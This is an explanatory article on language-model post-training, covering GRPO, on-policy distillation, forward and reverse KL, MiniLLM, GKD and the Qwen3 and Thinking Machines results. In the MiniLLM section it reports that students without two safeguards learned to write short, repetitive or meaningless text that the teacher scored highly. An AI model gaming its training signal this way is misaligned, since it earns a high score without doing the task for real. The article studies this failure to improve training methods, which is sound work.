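# On-Policy Distillation and Rubric-Based Rewards in the Post-Training of Language Models

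## What problem do on-policy distillation and rubric rewards solve?

On-policy distillation and rubric-based rewards are two ways to train a language model on text it has written. In on-policy distillation, a second model, the teacher, scores each token (a word or a piece of one). With a rubric-based reward, a grader model checks the whole response against a written list of criteria. Both methods are used in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful one, and both spread quickly in 2025 and 2026.

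A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To write, the model draws a token from its probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats, so each token it produces becomes part of the input for all the later ones. Researchers call the model a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions.

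A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

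### Three established kinds of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. It uses the same loss as pretraining but leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts. People wrote most of the early examples. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples, by Lambert's account, while Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly generated by other models. When the examples come from a stronger model, SFT is already a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher.

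Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes a complete response, called a rollout, and a program scores it, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a final answer with the known one. In *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for competition mathematics, the reward is 1 for a matching answer and −1 for anything else. Answers such as (a + √b)/c are awkward for a program to compare, so the team had a language model rewrite the questions to ask for an integer, such as a + b + c.

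Preference learning starts from judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. The usual way to turn such judgements into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden score r and that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the percentages. A reward model is a language model that outputs one such score per response. Developers fit it to the recorded choices, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative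 to the rejected one.

### From scores to updates

A score by itself does not tell the training algorithm what to do. A reward of 1 on a problem the model always solves is no news, and the same reward on a problem it nearly always fails is worth a great deal. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the *advantage*, which is how much better a rollout did than some baseline. Older methods got the baseline from an additional model, often about as large as the policy, which had to learn to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

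1. Sample a group of rollouts for the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DAPO*).
2. Score each one.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and, usually, divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage.
4. Make every token of a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to its size and within limits that keep any single update small.

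The arithmetic for a group of eight, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, looks like this:

| Correct rollouts | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

Step 3 includes the word "usually" because the division is disputed and some variants of GRPO omit it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division biases training by weighting questions differently according to their difficulty. In the table, it multiplies the 7–1 group's raw advantages by three and the even group's by two. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further, claiming that prompts whose rollouts nearly all get the same reward end up with larger advantages than evenly split ones. In the 7–1 group, that is true of the one rollout whose reward differs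 (2.65, against 1 in the even group), but the average advantage has a magnitude of only 0.66, against 1 in the even group. The division does bias training, but less than the guide suggests.

When all scores in a group are the same, as in the last row of the table, the advantage formula divides zero by zero. Implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often when prompts are very easy or very hard for the model. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the probability that a group of G rollouts is all right or all wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G, which *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) uses to analyse the problem. For eight rollouts, this is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9, and 92% at p = 0.99. On the hard side, a model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about two times in three.

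So a fixed set of prompts provides less training signal as the model improves. *DAPO* discards uniform groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, this change raised the model's score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain in a series of changes that started from a score of 30%. The developers reported these figures themselves, and because they added each change on top of the previous ones, the gain from this one alone is uncertain.

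GRPO can use any scoring method that produces one number per response. *DeepSeekMath* itself used a learned reward model and no answer checker.

### Text the student would not have written

SFT and GRPO differ in whose text the model learns from. Training is *on-policy* when the text comes from the current version of the student, the model in training, and *off-policy* when it comes from anywhere else. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) also counts a response as off-policy if the student wrote it before its last few updates, even if a teacher scores it afresh. SFT on a teacher's responses is off-policy. GRPO is on-policy if the student makes only one update on each batch of rollouts, but in practice it often makes several, so the later updates are slightly off-policy.

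Text written by someone else covers only the situations its author encountered. When a student model is trained to imitate a teacher's worked solutions, its training data contains thousands of correct first steps and their continuations, but few examples of what to do after a wrong first step, because the teacher rarely takes one. If the student later takes a wrong first step on its own, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, which makes another error more likely.

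This problem is older than language models. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied it for programs that learn to act by copying an expert, in tasks such as steering a car in a racing game. Suppose the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, as measured in the situations the expert meets. Over T steps one might expect it to make about εT mistakes. But when the learner acts for itself, each mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes, and in the worst case the extra cost is of order εT². (Cost here runs from 0 to 1 per step.)

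If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the naive expectation is 0.1 mistakes and the bound is 10. Ross and colleagues also cite a constructed example, similar to the case of a language model, in which a predictor trains with the correct previous item as its input but must then run on its own previous output. With the same values of ε and T, the formula for this example gives about 4.7 mistakes, 47 times the naive figure.

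Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. Then it acts for itself, and the expert labels every situation it reaches, including those caused by its own mistakes, with the action the expert would have taken. These labels go into the dataset, the learner retrains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. Under the paper's assumptions, the extra cost falls to the order of uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If some mistakes are beyond recovery, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

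How far this result applies to language models is a matter of judgement. The εT² figure is a worst case, and a response can still be good even if it contains many words that the teacher would not have chosen. The recovery condition is also demanding. Song and Zheng point out that the theorem leaves open whether a teacher gives reliable guidance after a student's error, and whether the student can learn from it. Still, the dependence on length may matter for language models, because their responses have become very long. *DAPO*, for example, allows up to 20,480 tokens for one solution. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a training service, also describes compounding error as worst on long sequences.

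### One number per response

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the student trains on its own text, including its mistakes, but the reward provides little detail. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student wrongly answers an arithmetic problem with 21. The reward indicates that the attempt failed, but not whether the error was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic itself. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout, whether the rollout has fifty tokens or twenty thousand, and GRPO in its basic form gives each of those tokens the same advantage. The correct early steps of a failed solution therefore become less probable along with the mistake. These errors in credit assignment tend to average out over many rollouts, but that requires a lot of sampling.

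The article compares this to learning chess by playing without a coach, where a player finds out only at the end whether they won. In the same analogy, SFT on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a beginner seldom reaches.

*DeepSeekMath* also tried finer feedback, using a reward model that scored each step of the reasoning so that tokens at different points in a solution received different advantages. Such a model has to be trained on judgements of individual steps, which people or an automated process must supply.

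Verifiable rewards are also limited to tasks whose answers a program can check. *DAPO* rewrites questions to get such answers. Requests for medical advice, a research report or a letter of complaint can't be rewritten this way. Reward models trained on preferences can score responses to these requests, and for years they were the standard way to do so. But they give only a score, and Shan and Shao (2026) object in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the score doesn't show why one response did well and another badly.

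On-policy distillation addresses the lack of detail in reinforcement learning's feedback. The student writes a response, the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token, and training compares these probabilities with the student's own. The procedure resembles DAgger, which Thinking Machines names as an inspiration, with the teacher as the expert. It combines reinforcement learning's use of the student's own text with SFT's token-by-token signal. It needs no answer key, but it does need a teacher worth learning from. According to Lambert, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 all use a version with several specialist teachers to merge their skills into one final model.

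Rubrics address the limited range. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might require that the response tell the reader when to call an ambulance and avoid naming a diagnosis it cannot support. A grader model decides which criteria the response meets. In the common form of the method, these verdicts, weighted by importance, add up to a single reward that GRPO can use like any other. The feedback is still one number per response, but it is more finely graded than right or wrong, so the rollouts in a group should less often all receive the same reward, which would leave the model nothing to learn from.

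## How does a student learn from a teacher's scoring of its own text?

On-policy distillation needs two models that can assign probabilities to the same text. One round of training has four steps, which Thinking Machines added to an ordinary reinforcement-learning program:

1. The student samples a response to a prompt, and the program records the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) that the student gave each token.
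2. The teacher processes the prompt and response and computes the log-probability it would have given each of those same tokens.
3. For each token, the program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The difference is the token's advantage: positive where the teacher gave the token a higher probability than the student did, negative where it gave a lower one.
4. The program updates the student much as in GRPO, except that each token now has its own advantage.

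Step 2 takes little compute for the size of the teacher, because the teacher can score every position in a finished response in a single pass. Writing a response takes a separate pass for every token. Many reinforcement-learning programs already compare the student with its starting model in this way, to penalise the student for drifting too far from it. Replacing the starting model with the teacher can be a one-line change.

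The subtraction in step 3 only makes sense if both models divide text into the same tokens. *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, Helwig's documentation for this method in the open-source training library verl, therefore requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. They usually come from the same model family, such as a Qwen3-32B teacher and a Qwen3-8B student.

In an example of this scoring from Thinking Machines, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student was asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began the phrases leading to the error. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding arithmetic. Each token's score measures agreement with the teacher given the text so far, not correctness.

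### Forward and reverse KL

The quantity that this loop reduces is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the student gives token v the probability p(v) and the teacher gives it q(v), there are two versions, each summed over all tokens v:

reverse KL = KL(student || teacher) = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

forward KL = KL(teacher || student) = Σ q(v) · ln(q(v) / p(v))

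Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student's and teacher's distributions match and positive otherwise. Reverse KL weights each difference between the distributions by the student's probability, and forward KL weights it by the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens can follow:

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
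| Teacher's probability | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Advantage if sampled | ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 | ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.85 | 0 |

The reverse KL is 0.6 × 1.099 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.405 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The forward KL is 0.7 × 0.847 − 0.2 × 1.099 = 0.373 nats. The student samples Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra 30%, so its average advantage is −0.405, the negative of the reverse KL. Raising the average advantage is therefore the same as lowering the reverse KL, even though a single token's advantage can be well above zero.

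The choice of divergence matters when the student can't match its teacher exactly, as is usual for a small student. A student that could match it exactly would learn the same distribution under either divergence. Suppose a teacher writes recipes with two quantities, using metric units for both in 49.5% of recipes, imperial units for both in another 49.5%, and one of each in 1%. The student is too limited to base its second choice of units on its first, so it can only learn one fixed probability of using metric units, which applies to both quantities.

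| Student writes metric | Recipes with mixed units | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99% of the time | 2% | 3.87 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is lowest at 50%, where the student covers both of the teacher's styles but half of its recipes are muddles that the teacher hardly ever produces. Reverse KL is lowest at about 99% (or, equally, 1%), where the student writes one style cleanly but almost never produces the other. Forward KL is usually called *mode-covering* and reverse KL *mode-seeking*.

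SFT on a teacher's responses amounts to minimising forward KL. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argued that this is the wrong target for a small model that has to generate text, because a model forced to cover everything the teacher might write also puts probability on text the teacher would not write. Reverse KL, however, reduces the variety of the student's text, a drawback discussed again among the method's failures.

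### How a score changes the student

A model first computes a number called a *logit* for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The update in step 4 is a *policy gradient*, the standard update in reinforcement learning. For a sampled token with advantage A, it changes that token's logit in proportion to A · (1 − p) and every other token's logit in proportion to −A · p, where p is the student's current probability for the token in question. (Real training changes parameters that many positions share, so this is a simplification.)

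| Sampled token | How often | Sydney's logit | Canberra's logit | Melbourne's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 60% | −0.44 | +0.33 | +0.11 |
| Canberra | 30% | −0.51 | +0.59 | −0.08 |
| Melbourne | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.42 | +0.38 | +0.04 |

The average row is exactly the change that would lower the reverse KL fastest. The sampled update is therefore unbiased, or correct on average, though any one sample can be some way off. A common way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline from the advantage. Song and Zheng's vOPD method subtracts the average advantage at the position, here −0.405. This leaves the average update unchanged but doesn't always reduce the noise. In the Canberra example, it roughly triples the variance of individual updates.

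The program has to treat the advantage as a fixed number while it computes the update. If it differentiated the log-probability difference directly, the teacher's term would drop out because it does not depend on the student's parameters, and the update would be the same for any teacher. According to Helwig, verl stops with an error if someone configures it to do this.

When more of the teacher's probabilities are available, the program can compute the divergence directly from its formula and backpropagate through it. This means working out how each of the student's parameters affects the divergence and adjusting them all accordingly. The student still samples the response, but the correction at each position no longer depends on which token it drew there. This method also works for forward KL, where the change to each logit is the teacher's probability minus the student's: −0.40 for Sydney,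 +0.40 for Canberra, and 0 for Melbourne.

Helwig warns against combining the two methods by computing a forward KL over many tokens and using it as the reward in a policy gradient. Suppose the student samples a token on which it already agrees with the teacher, while the two disagree about other tokens. The divergence is positive, so the reward is negative, and the policy gradient lowers the probability of the sampled token even though the student and teacher agreed on it.

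### A penalty does not name a replacement

In the table above, sampling Sydney raises Canberra's logit as much as it does only because the student already gave Canberra 30%. If the student instead gave Sydney 60%, Canberra 0.1% and Melbourne 39.9%, with the teacher unchanged, sampling Sydney would still give an advantage of −1.10. Canberra's logit would then rise by only 0.001 and Melbourne's by 0.44, although the teacher gives Melbourne only 10%.

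A penalty on a sampled token lowers that token's probability and redistributes the difference among the other tokens according to the student's existing probabilities. As Song and Zheng put it, suppressing a token does not identify a useful replacement. The student would get a signal of how much the teacher favours "Canberra" only by sampling that token, which happens about once in a thousand tries. The advantage would then be very large, at +6.55.

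Using the teacher's probabilities for all three tokens does not solve the problem if the loss is still reverse KL. The exact reverse-KL update raises Canberra's logit by only 0.008, because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability for it, while the forward-KL update raises the logit by 0.70. The direction of the divergence matters here at least as much as the number of tokens compared.

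Some newer methods explicitly give the student alternatives to the tokens it sampled. AOPD, which Song and Zheng describe, adds the teacher's most probable tokens as targets wherever the sampled token's advantage is zero or negative. A more common approach is to train the student on suitable text first. Thinking Machines starts from students that have already had SFT, reasoning that SFT can give probability to tokens the student would never otherwise produce, and that training with reverse KL can then select among them.

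### One token, a few tokens or the whole vocabulary

The loop at the beginning uses only the teacher's probability for the sampled token at each position. *Full-vocabulary* distillation compares the two models on every token in the vocabulary, which often has well over a hundred thousand tokens. *Top-k* distillation compares them only on the k tokens with the highest probability under one of the models, often the student.

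For one response of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the options compare as follows:

| | Teacher probabilities to store | Correction at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 10,000 | Right on average, noisy |
| Top 16 | 160,000 | Steady, but omits the other tokens |
| Full vocabulary | 1.5 billion | Exact |

At two bytes per number, the teacher's full-vocabulary probabilities take up 3 gigabytes for a single response, and the student's take up as much again. The teacher computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary anyway, so the extra work is mostly in storing, moving and differentiating the results. A program need not hold all the numbers at once. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes a routine that processes the vocabulary in blocks, keeps only running totals, and computes the exact divergence. The claim in *OPRD* (2026) that full-vocabulary storage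 is infeasible for long responses therefore seems too strong.

Top-k is a simpler way to save memory, and a small k covers most of the probability. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the teacher's top 16 tokens held most of its probability and took 144 MiB per batch to store. The result depends on how the remaining tokens are handled. One common version drops them and rescales the kept probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2 in the original Canberra example, this changes the reverse KL from 0.405 to 0.450. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) instead groups all the omitted tokens into one extra category. This gives exactly 0.405 in the example because Melbourne is the only omitted token. If the category held more than one token, the comparison would miss any difference in how the teacher and student divide probability among them.

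Software also limits the choice of loss. Helwig notes that the servers that usually run the teacher return log-probabilities for the sampled token and the teacher's own top k tokens, but not for an arbitrary list such as the student's top k. So verl offers forward KL over the teacher's top k but not reverse KL over the student's.

Does the extra information produce a better student? Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested this with a student of 1.5 billion parameters and a teacher made by further reinforcement learning on that same model. Across three mathematics competitions, sampled-token training did about as well as top-k with k = 4, 16 or 64. Only k = 1 was clearly worse, with sudden spikes in the size of the updates. (If the program rescales over a single token, both models give it probability 1 and the divergence is always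 zero, so the k = 1 run must have scored the token in some other way.)

A second experiment helps explain why so few tokens are enough. Tokens in both models' top 16 held 97–99% of the probability, and training on them alone nearly matched training on the student's full top 16.

Other results favour using more of the vocabulary. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 84.1 and 60.0 on two evaluations after full-vocabulary training, against 82.1 and 57.3 after sampled-token training. *Look Before You Select* (2026) proposes SparseOPD, which uses the full-vocabulary update to choose which tokens to correct, and reports that it outperformed both sampled-token and top-k training in all six settings tested. In the paper's constructed example, which also shows the replacement problem, full-vocabulary training would suppress the word "sum", while an update from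 one sampled token promotes it.

These findings are compatible. The teacher in Li and colleagues' comparison was derived from the student, so most of the useful corrections probably lay among tokens to which the student already gave substantial probability. A less closely related teacher and student have more to gain from comparing more tokens at each position. But *Self-Distilled Reasoner* measured gains of a few points at most, and *Look Before You Select* tests its own proposal, so sampled-token training remains a reasonable default when memory is limited.

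### Credit for what comes later

Each token affects all the later ones, but the basic loop gives it only its own advantage.

Suppose the teacher and student both open a certain proof with induction half the time and contradiction half the time, so the advantage of either opening is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The student then writes good induction proofs, with later advantages adding up to −1, but makes serious mistakes in proofs by contradiction, where they add up to −20. Under the basic loop, the student keeps choosing contradiction half the time and slowly learns to correct the tokens where it goes wrong. Under a *sequence-level* objective, each token is also credited with the advantages of the tokens that follow it, so the student learns to open with contradiction less often and use induction more.

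On paper the two objectives look identical. Li and colleagues show that the reverse KL between whole responses equals the sum of the per-token reverse KLs along the student's own text. The difference is in the update: the basic loop treats the text before each token as given, and the sequence-level update takes into account that the student's choices produced it. The full credit for the token at position t is

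R_t = A_t + A_(t+1) + … + A_T,

where A_t is the advantage from step 3 and T is the length of the response.

R_t is the right quantity in theory, and Song and Zheng cite a formal counterexample, much like the proof above, in which per-token credit never corrects an early decision. But R_t can be the sum of thousands of noisy terms. One compromise is to multiply each later advantage by a discount factor γ for every step of distance, so that γ = 0 gives the basic loop and γ = 1 gives the full sum. In tests of one such method, γOPD, setting γ = 1 led to much larger updates, and the student's probabilities quickly collapsed onto a few tokens. An intermediate γ worked better. Thinking Machines reports no benefit from discount factors above zero, so it uses zero.

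### The origins: MiniLLM and GKD

Two papers from June 2023 introduced most of these ideas to language models. Gu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research, chose the sequence-level objective with reverse KL, and their MiniLLM needed three devices to make it work:

- *Single-step decomposition.* The program computes the immediate part of the credit exactly, by summing over the vocabulary, and relies on sampling only for the later part. This makes the updates less noisy.
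- *Teacher-mixed sampling.* At each position the response comes from a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities, with weights in the update to compensate. Without this, small students sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly.
- *Length normalisation.* Advantages are negative on average, so a longer response collects a larger total penalty, and the student can improve its score by writing nothing. Dividing the later credit by the number of remaining tokens removes this incentive.

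They tested the devices by removing one at a time, with the smallest GPT-2 model as the student and a GPT-2 of 1.5 billion parameters as the teacher. The scores are Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer:

| Training | Rouge-L |
|---|---|
| MiniLLM with all three devices | 24.6 |
| Without single-step decomposition | 23.7 |
| Without teacher-mixed sampling | 20.4 |
| Without length normalisation | 14.7 |
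| SFT only | 23.3 |

Removing either teacher mixing or length normalisation made the method perform worse than plain SFT. Reverse KL still fell during training in both cases, because the student learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless strings to which the teacher gave high probability. A teacher can thus give high probability to bad text, especially text it would never have begun itself. This qualifies Thinking Machines' description of reverse KL as "unhackable", even if, as it argues, a low value always corresponds to behaviour that is probable under the teacher.

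With all three devices, MiniLLM beat the standard methods in almost every comparison, on students of up to 7 billion parameters. For a LLaMA student with 7 billion parameters and a teacher with 13 billion, GPT-4 rated the student's responses at 76.4% of the score it gave the reference answers. The best older distillation method reached 73.7% and the teacher 79.0%, so MiniLLM closed about half of the gap between them. Gu and colleagues also measured the compounding errors that motivate on-policy training. The excess error kept growing along the response with the older methods, but was much lower with MiniLLM and stopped growing after about 150 tokens.

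Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, took the simpler route of per-token credit and direct backpropagation. Their method, Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), has two settings. One is λ, the fraction of training done on the student's own responses, with the remainder on a fixed dataset. The other is the divergence, which can be forward KL, reverse KL or a compromise between them, the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. The compromise compares each model with a blend of the two:

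The generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions is JSD(β) = β · KL(teacher || M) + (1 − β) · KL(student || M), where M = β · teacher + (1 − β) · student is a mixture of the two.

The generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like forward KL when β is near 0 and like reverse KL when β is near 1. Unlike either, it stays bounded even when the models disagree completely.

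The experiments used T5, a family of Google language models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. All the students had first been trained with SFT, because a teacher's corrections are of little use when the student's text is very poor. Training on the student's own responses improved the students 2.1 times as much as the standard distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school arithmetic.

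In summarisation, GKD trained on 5% of the articles, without human-written summaries, beat standard distillation trained on the whole dataset with its summaries. In arithmetic, results generally improved as λ rose beyond 25%. The best divergence depended on the task. Forward KL did well in arithmetic, a Jensen–Shannon compromise did best in translation, and reverse KL was much better than forward KL for following many kinds of instruction. In summarisation, the choice of divergence made little difference when the student always wrote its most probable token, but it made more difference when the student sampled at random.

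Agarwal and colleagues argued that GKD is simpler and more stable than MiniLLM because it does not backpropagate through the student's sampling and so needs none of the three devices. Later practice has mostly followed GKD on this point. The sampled-token loop uses MiniLLM's reverse KL but assigns credit per token, as GKD does, so the incentive to write nothing does not arise in the same form.

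## What does on-policy distillation gain over imitation and reinforcement learning?

The best-known evidence for on-policy distillation comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Alibaba trained its flagship models in four stages, two of them reinforcement learning. For six smaller models, it replaced all four with distillation, first through SFT on the responses of larger Qwen3 models and then through on-policy distillation with one of those models as the teacher. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the on-policy step with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, already trained with SFT, and used only mathematics and coding prompts.

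| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation produced the better student with a tenth of the GPU hours, but the 1,800 hours exclude the teacher's training. The larger models had already been through the compute-heavy training that the student skipped. One of them, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rose from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024 during 170 steps of reinforcement learning. Alibaba wanted the large models anyway and used them to teach six students, so distillation did save it GPU hours. A developer who trained a teacher just for this student would save GPU hours only if training the teacher took fewer than about 16,000.

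The Qwen team also argues that distillation lets a student solve problems it could not solve before. They measure this with pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left pass@64 unchanged at 90.0% for AIME 2024 and 83.3% for AIME 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to one more problem solved.

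### A saving of 9 to 30 times

In October 2025, Thinking Machines tried to replicate the Qwen3 result, but measured the saving relative to further SFT. Its student, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 prompts with responses from another Qwen model. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each.

Thinking Machines estimated that its SFT baseline would need about two million prompts to reach 70%. It extrapolated this figure from the trend of its SFT run, which stopped short of 70%, and calls the estimate optimistic because the trend could stall. Two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, reached 55.5% and 69.7% after SFT on 800,000 prompts.

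The size of the saving depends on which of these costs count (in units of 10^20 arithmetic operations):

| From 60% to 70% | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| More SFT (extrapolated) | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.84 | 0.82 |

- *Nine times.* If someone has already published the teacher's responses, SFT only costs the student's training: 15 / (0.84 + 0.82) ≈ 9.
- *Eighteen times.* The teacher's scoring adds little to GPU time, and leaving it out gives 15 / 0.82 ≈ 18.
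- *Thirty times.* If the teacher must first write the responses for SFT, the ratio is (34 + 15) / (0.84 + 0.82) ≈ 30.

All three ratios are measured from the 60% checkpoint. The SFT row matches the compute for the 1.6 million additional prompts, without the first 400,000. Both routes need those first prompts, and including their compute on both sides reduces the saving to between 3.4 and 4.4 times, which is the more useful figure for someone starting from a base model.

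### Copying a policy that reinforcement learning found

Thinking Machines compared the two training signals more directly in another experiment. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the resulting model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps of distillation. Thinking Machines estimates that distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less compute. The reduction in compute was larger because distillation also worked with smaller batches and shorter rollouts.

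The company argues that reinforcement learning teaches only O(1) bits per rollout because a single reward carries limited information, whereas distillation teaches O(N) bits, which can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, N. This argument correctly predicts that distillation is more efficient, but it is a poor guide to the size of the saving. Rollouts in mathematics often run to thousands of tokens, yet the measured saving was far below a thousandfold. Most token scores presumably add little information, because the student and teacher already agree at most positions and neighbouring scores often reflect the same mistake.

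The two methods also had different tasks in the experiment. Reinforcement learning had to find a good policy by trial and error, and Thinking Machines thinks this search uses most of its compute. Distillation only had to copy the final policy, skipping the intermediate ones, but it depended on the 70 steps of reinforcement learning that produced that policy.

On-policy distillation needs surprisingly little data. In a variant of the experiment, Thinking Machines trained the student on a single prompt, a calculus exercise about a limit, for 20 steps of 256 rollouts each. The student came close to the teacher's AIME score. Reinforcement learning on one repeated prompt often just teaches the model to memorise the answer, but here the teacher scored every token of 5,120 different attempts. The student more likely learned a general way of working through problems, which it could combine with knowledge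 it already had, since one exercise can't teach the content of competition mathematics.

### Restoring forgotten behaviour

Training a model on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier. Thinking Machines ran into this problem when it taught Qwen3-8B about the company's internal documents. The table shows the share of questions about the documents that the model answered correctly, and its score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

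| | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data consisted of Qwen3-8B's own responses to general prompts, mixed in to preserve its behaviour. No proportion of it kept instruction following at 85%, and even training on chat data alone lowered the score. For the repair, the original Qwen3-8B acted as the teacher and scored the damaged model's responses to general prompts.

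This teacher answered questions about the company less accurately than its student did, yet distillation did not lower the student's accuracy, probably because the prompts were unrelated to the documents and the teacher never scored an answer about them. The student's score on those questions even rose by five points without further training on documents, perhaps because a model that follows instructions better also makes better use of what it has learned.

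In a separate test, Thinking Machines found that SFT on Qwen3-32B's own responses made its instruction following worse at every practical learning rate (the setting for the size of each update). It suggests this happens because a finite batch of responses always differs a little from the model's exact probabilities, so each update moves the model slightly. The remaining responses are then off-policy, and the errors build up. In on-policy distillation, the student writes new responses as it changes while the teacher stays fixed, so any drift shows up as disagreement with the teacher, which training corrects.

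The company suggests alternating between training the model on new material and restoring its old behaviour with an earlier version of the model as teacher. One experiment with one measure of behaviour can't show how well this would work over many rounds. Nvidia has already used a related method, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026). It made an earlier checkpoint of Nemotron 3 Ultra one of the model's teachers, to protect skills that no other teacher covered.

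### Merging specialists

In multi-teacher distillation, developers make several copies of one model and train each with reinforcement learning in a single domain, such as mathematics or coding. These copies are the teachers, and the student is usually another copy of the same model. The student responds to prompts from every domain, and the teacher trained in each prompt's domain scores the student's tokens.

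Much of the appeal of distilling from several specialist models is organisational, because separate teams can work on the specialists in parallel, each with its own data and rewards. With joint reinforcement learning on all domains, a change to one domain can force the developers to retune the whole run. Other ways to combine skills include averaging the specialists' parameters and running SFT on one domain after another. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect" with these methods, in which one domain improves and another gets worse. KAT-Coder-V2.5 instead distils from five specialists, four of them for coding or agentic work (tasks in which a model acts through tools over many steps).

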